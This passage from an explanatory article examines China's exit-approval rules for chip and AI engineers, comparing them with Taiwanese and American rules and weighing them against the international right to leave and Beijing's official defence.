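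Taiwan's travel approval requirement is the closest to China's, but it comes from a published law, applies to one destination and depends on the person's work on listed technologies. Engineers in Taiwan can therefore look up whether it applies to them, while engineers in China may find out about their restrictions from an official or an employer. The American rules on US persons and deemed exports restrict what people may do and share, but they don't require chip engineers to get permission to travel.

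### The right to leave

Under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, everyone has the right to leave any country, including their own. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights includes the same right, but allows limits that are set out in law and necessary for purposes such as national security. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. In its 1999 guidance, the UN committee that monitors the covenant concluded that a state may not stop people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets.

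By that standard, the unpublished approvals are harder to defend than Article 4. The published regulations at least require a breach and, in most cases, written reasons. The approvals reportedly depend on a person's importance, and a spouse or child may need permission because of their relative's job. Safeguard Defenders, a human-rights group, argued in 2023 that China was expanding its use of exit bans and that many people had no effective way to challenge them.

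The National Immigration Administration told a state newspaper that the regulations would not affect ordinary travel, including tourism, family visits, study and business, according to Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026). An unnamed professor at China People's Police University said that Article 4 applies only when someone has broken a rule and may also have endangered industrial or technological security. According to the article, the United States can refuse a passport to someone whose activities abroad seriously damage its security, and Australia has a similar power.

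That comparison is reasonable for the published regulations, since many governments restrict travel on security grounds. The main difference is how decisions are reviewed. An American who is refused a passport can generally ask for a hearing and then sue in an independent court, while Chinese courts rarely overrule central ministries on security matters. Beijing's defence also doesn't address the approval requirement. As the professor reads it, Article 4 poses no risk to a DeepSeek researcher who has broken no rule, but that researcher may still need permission to attend a conference in Vancouver.
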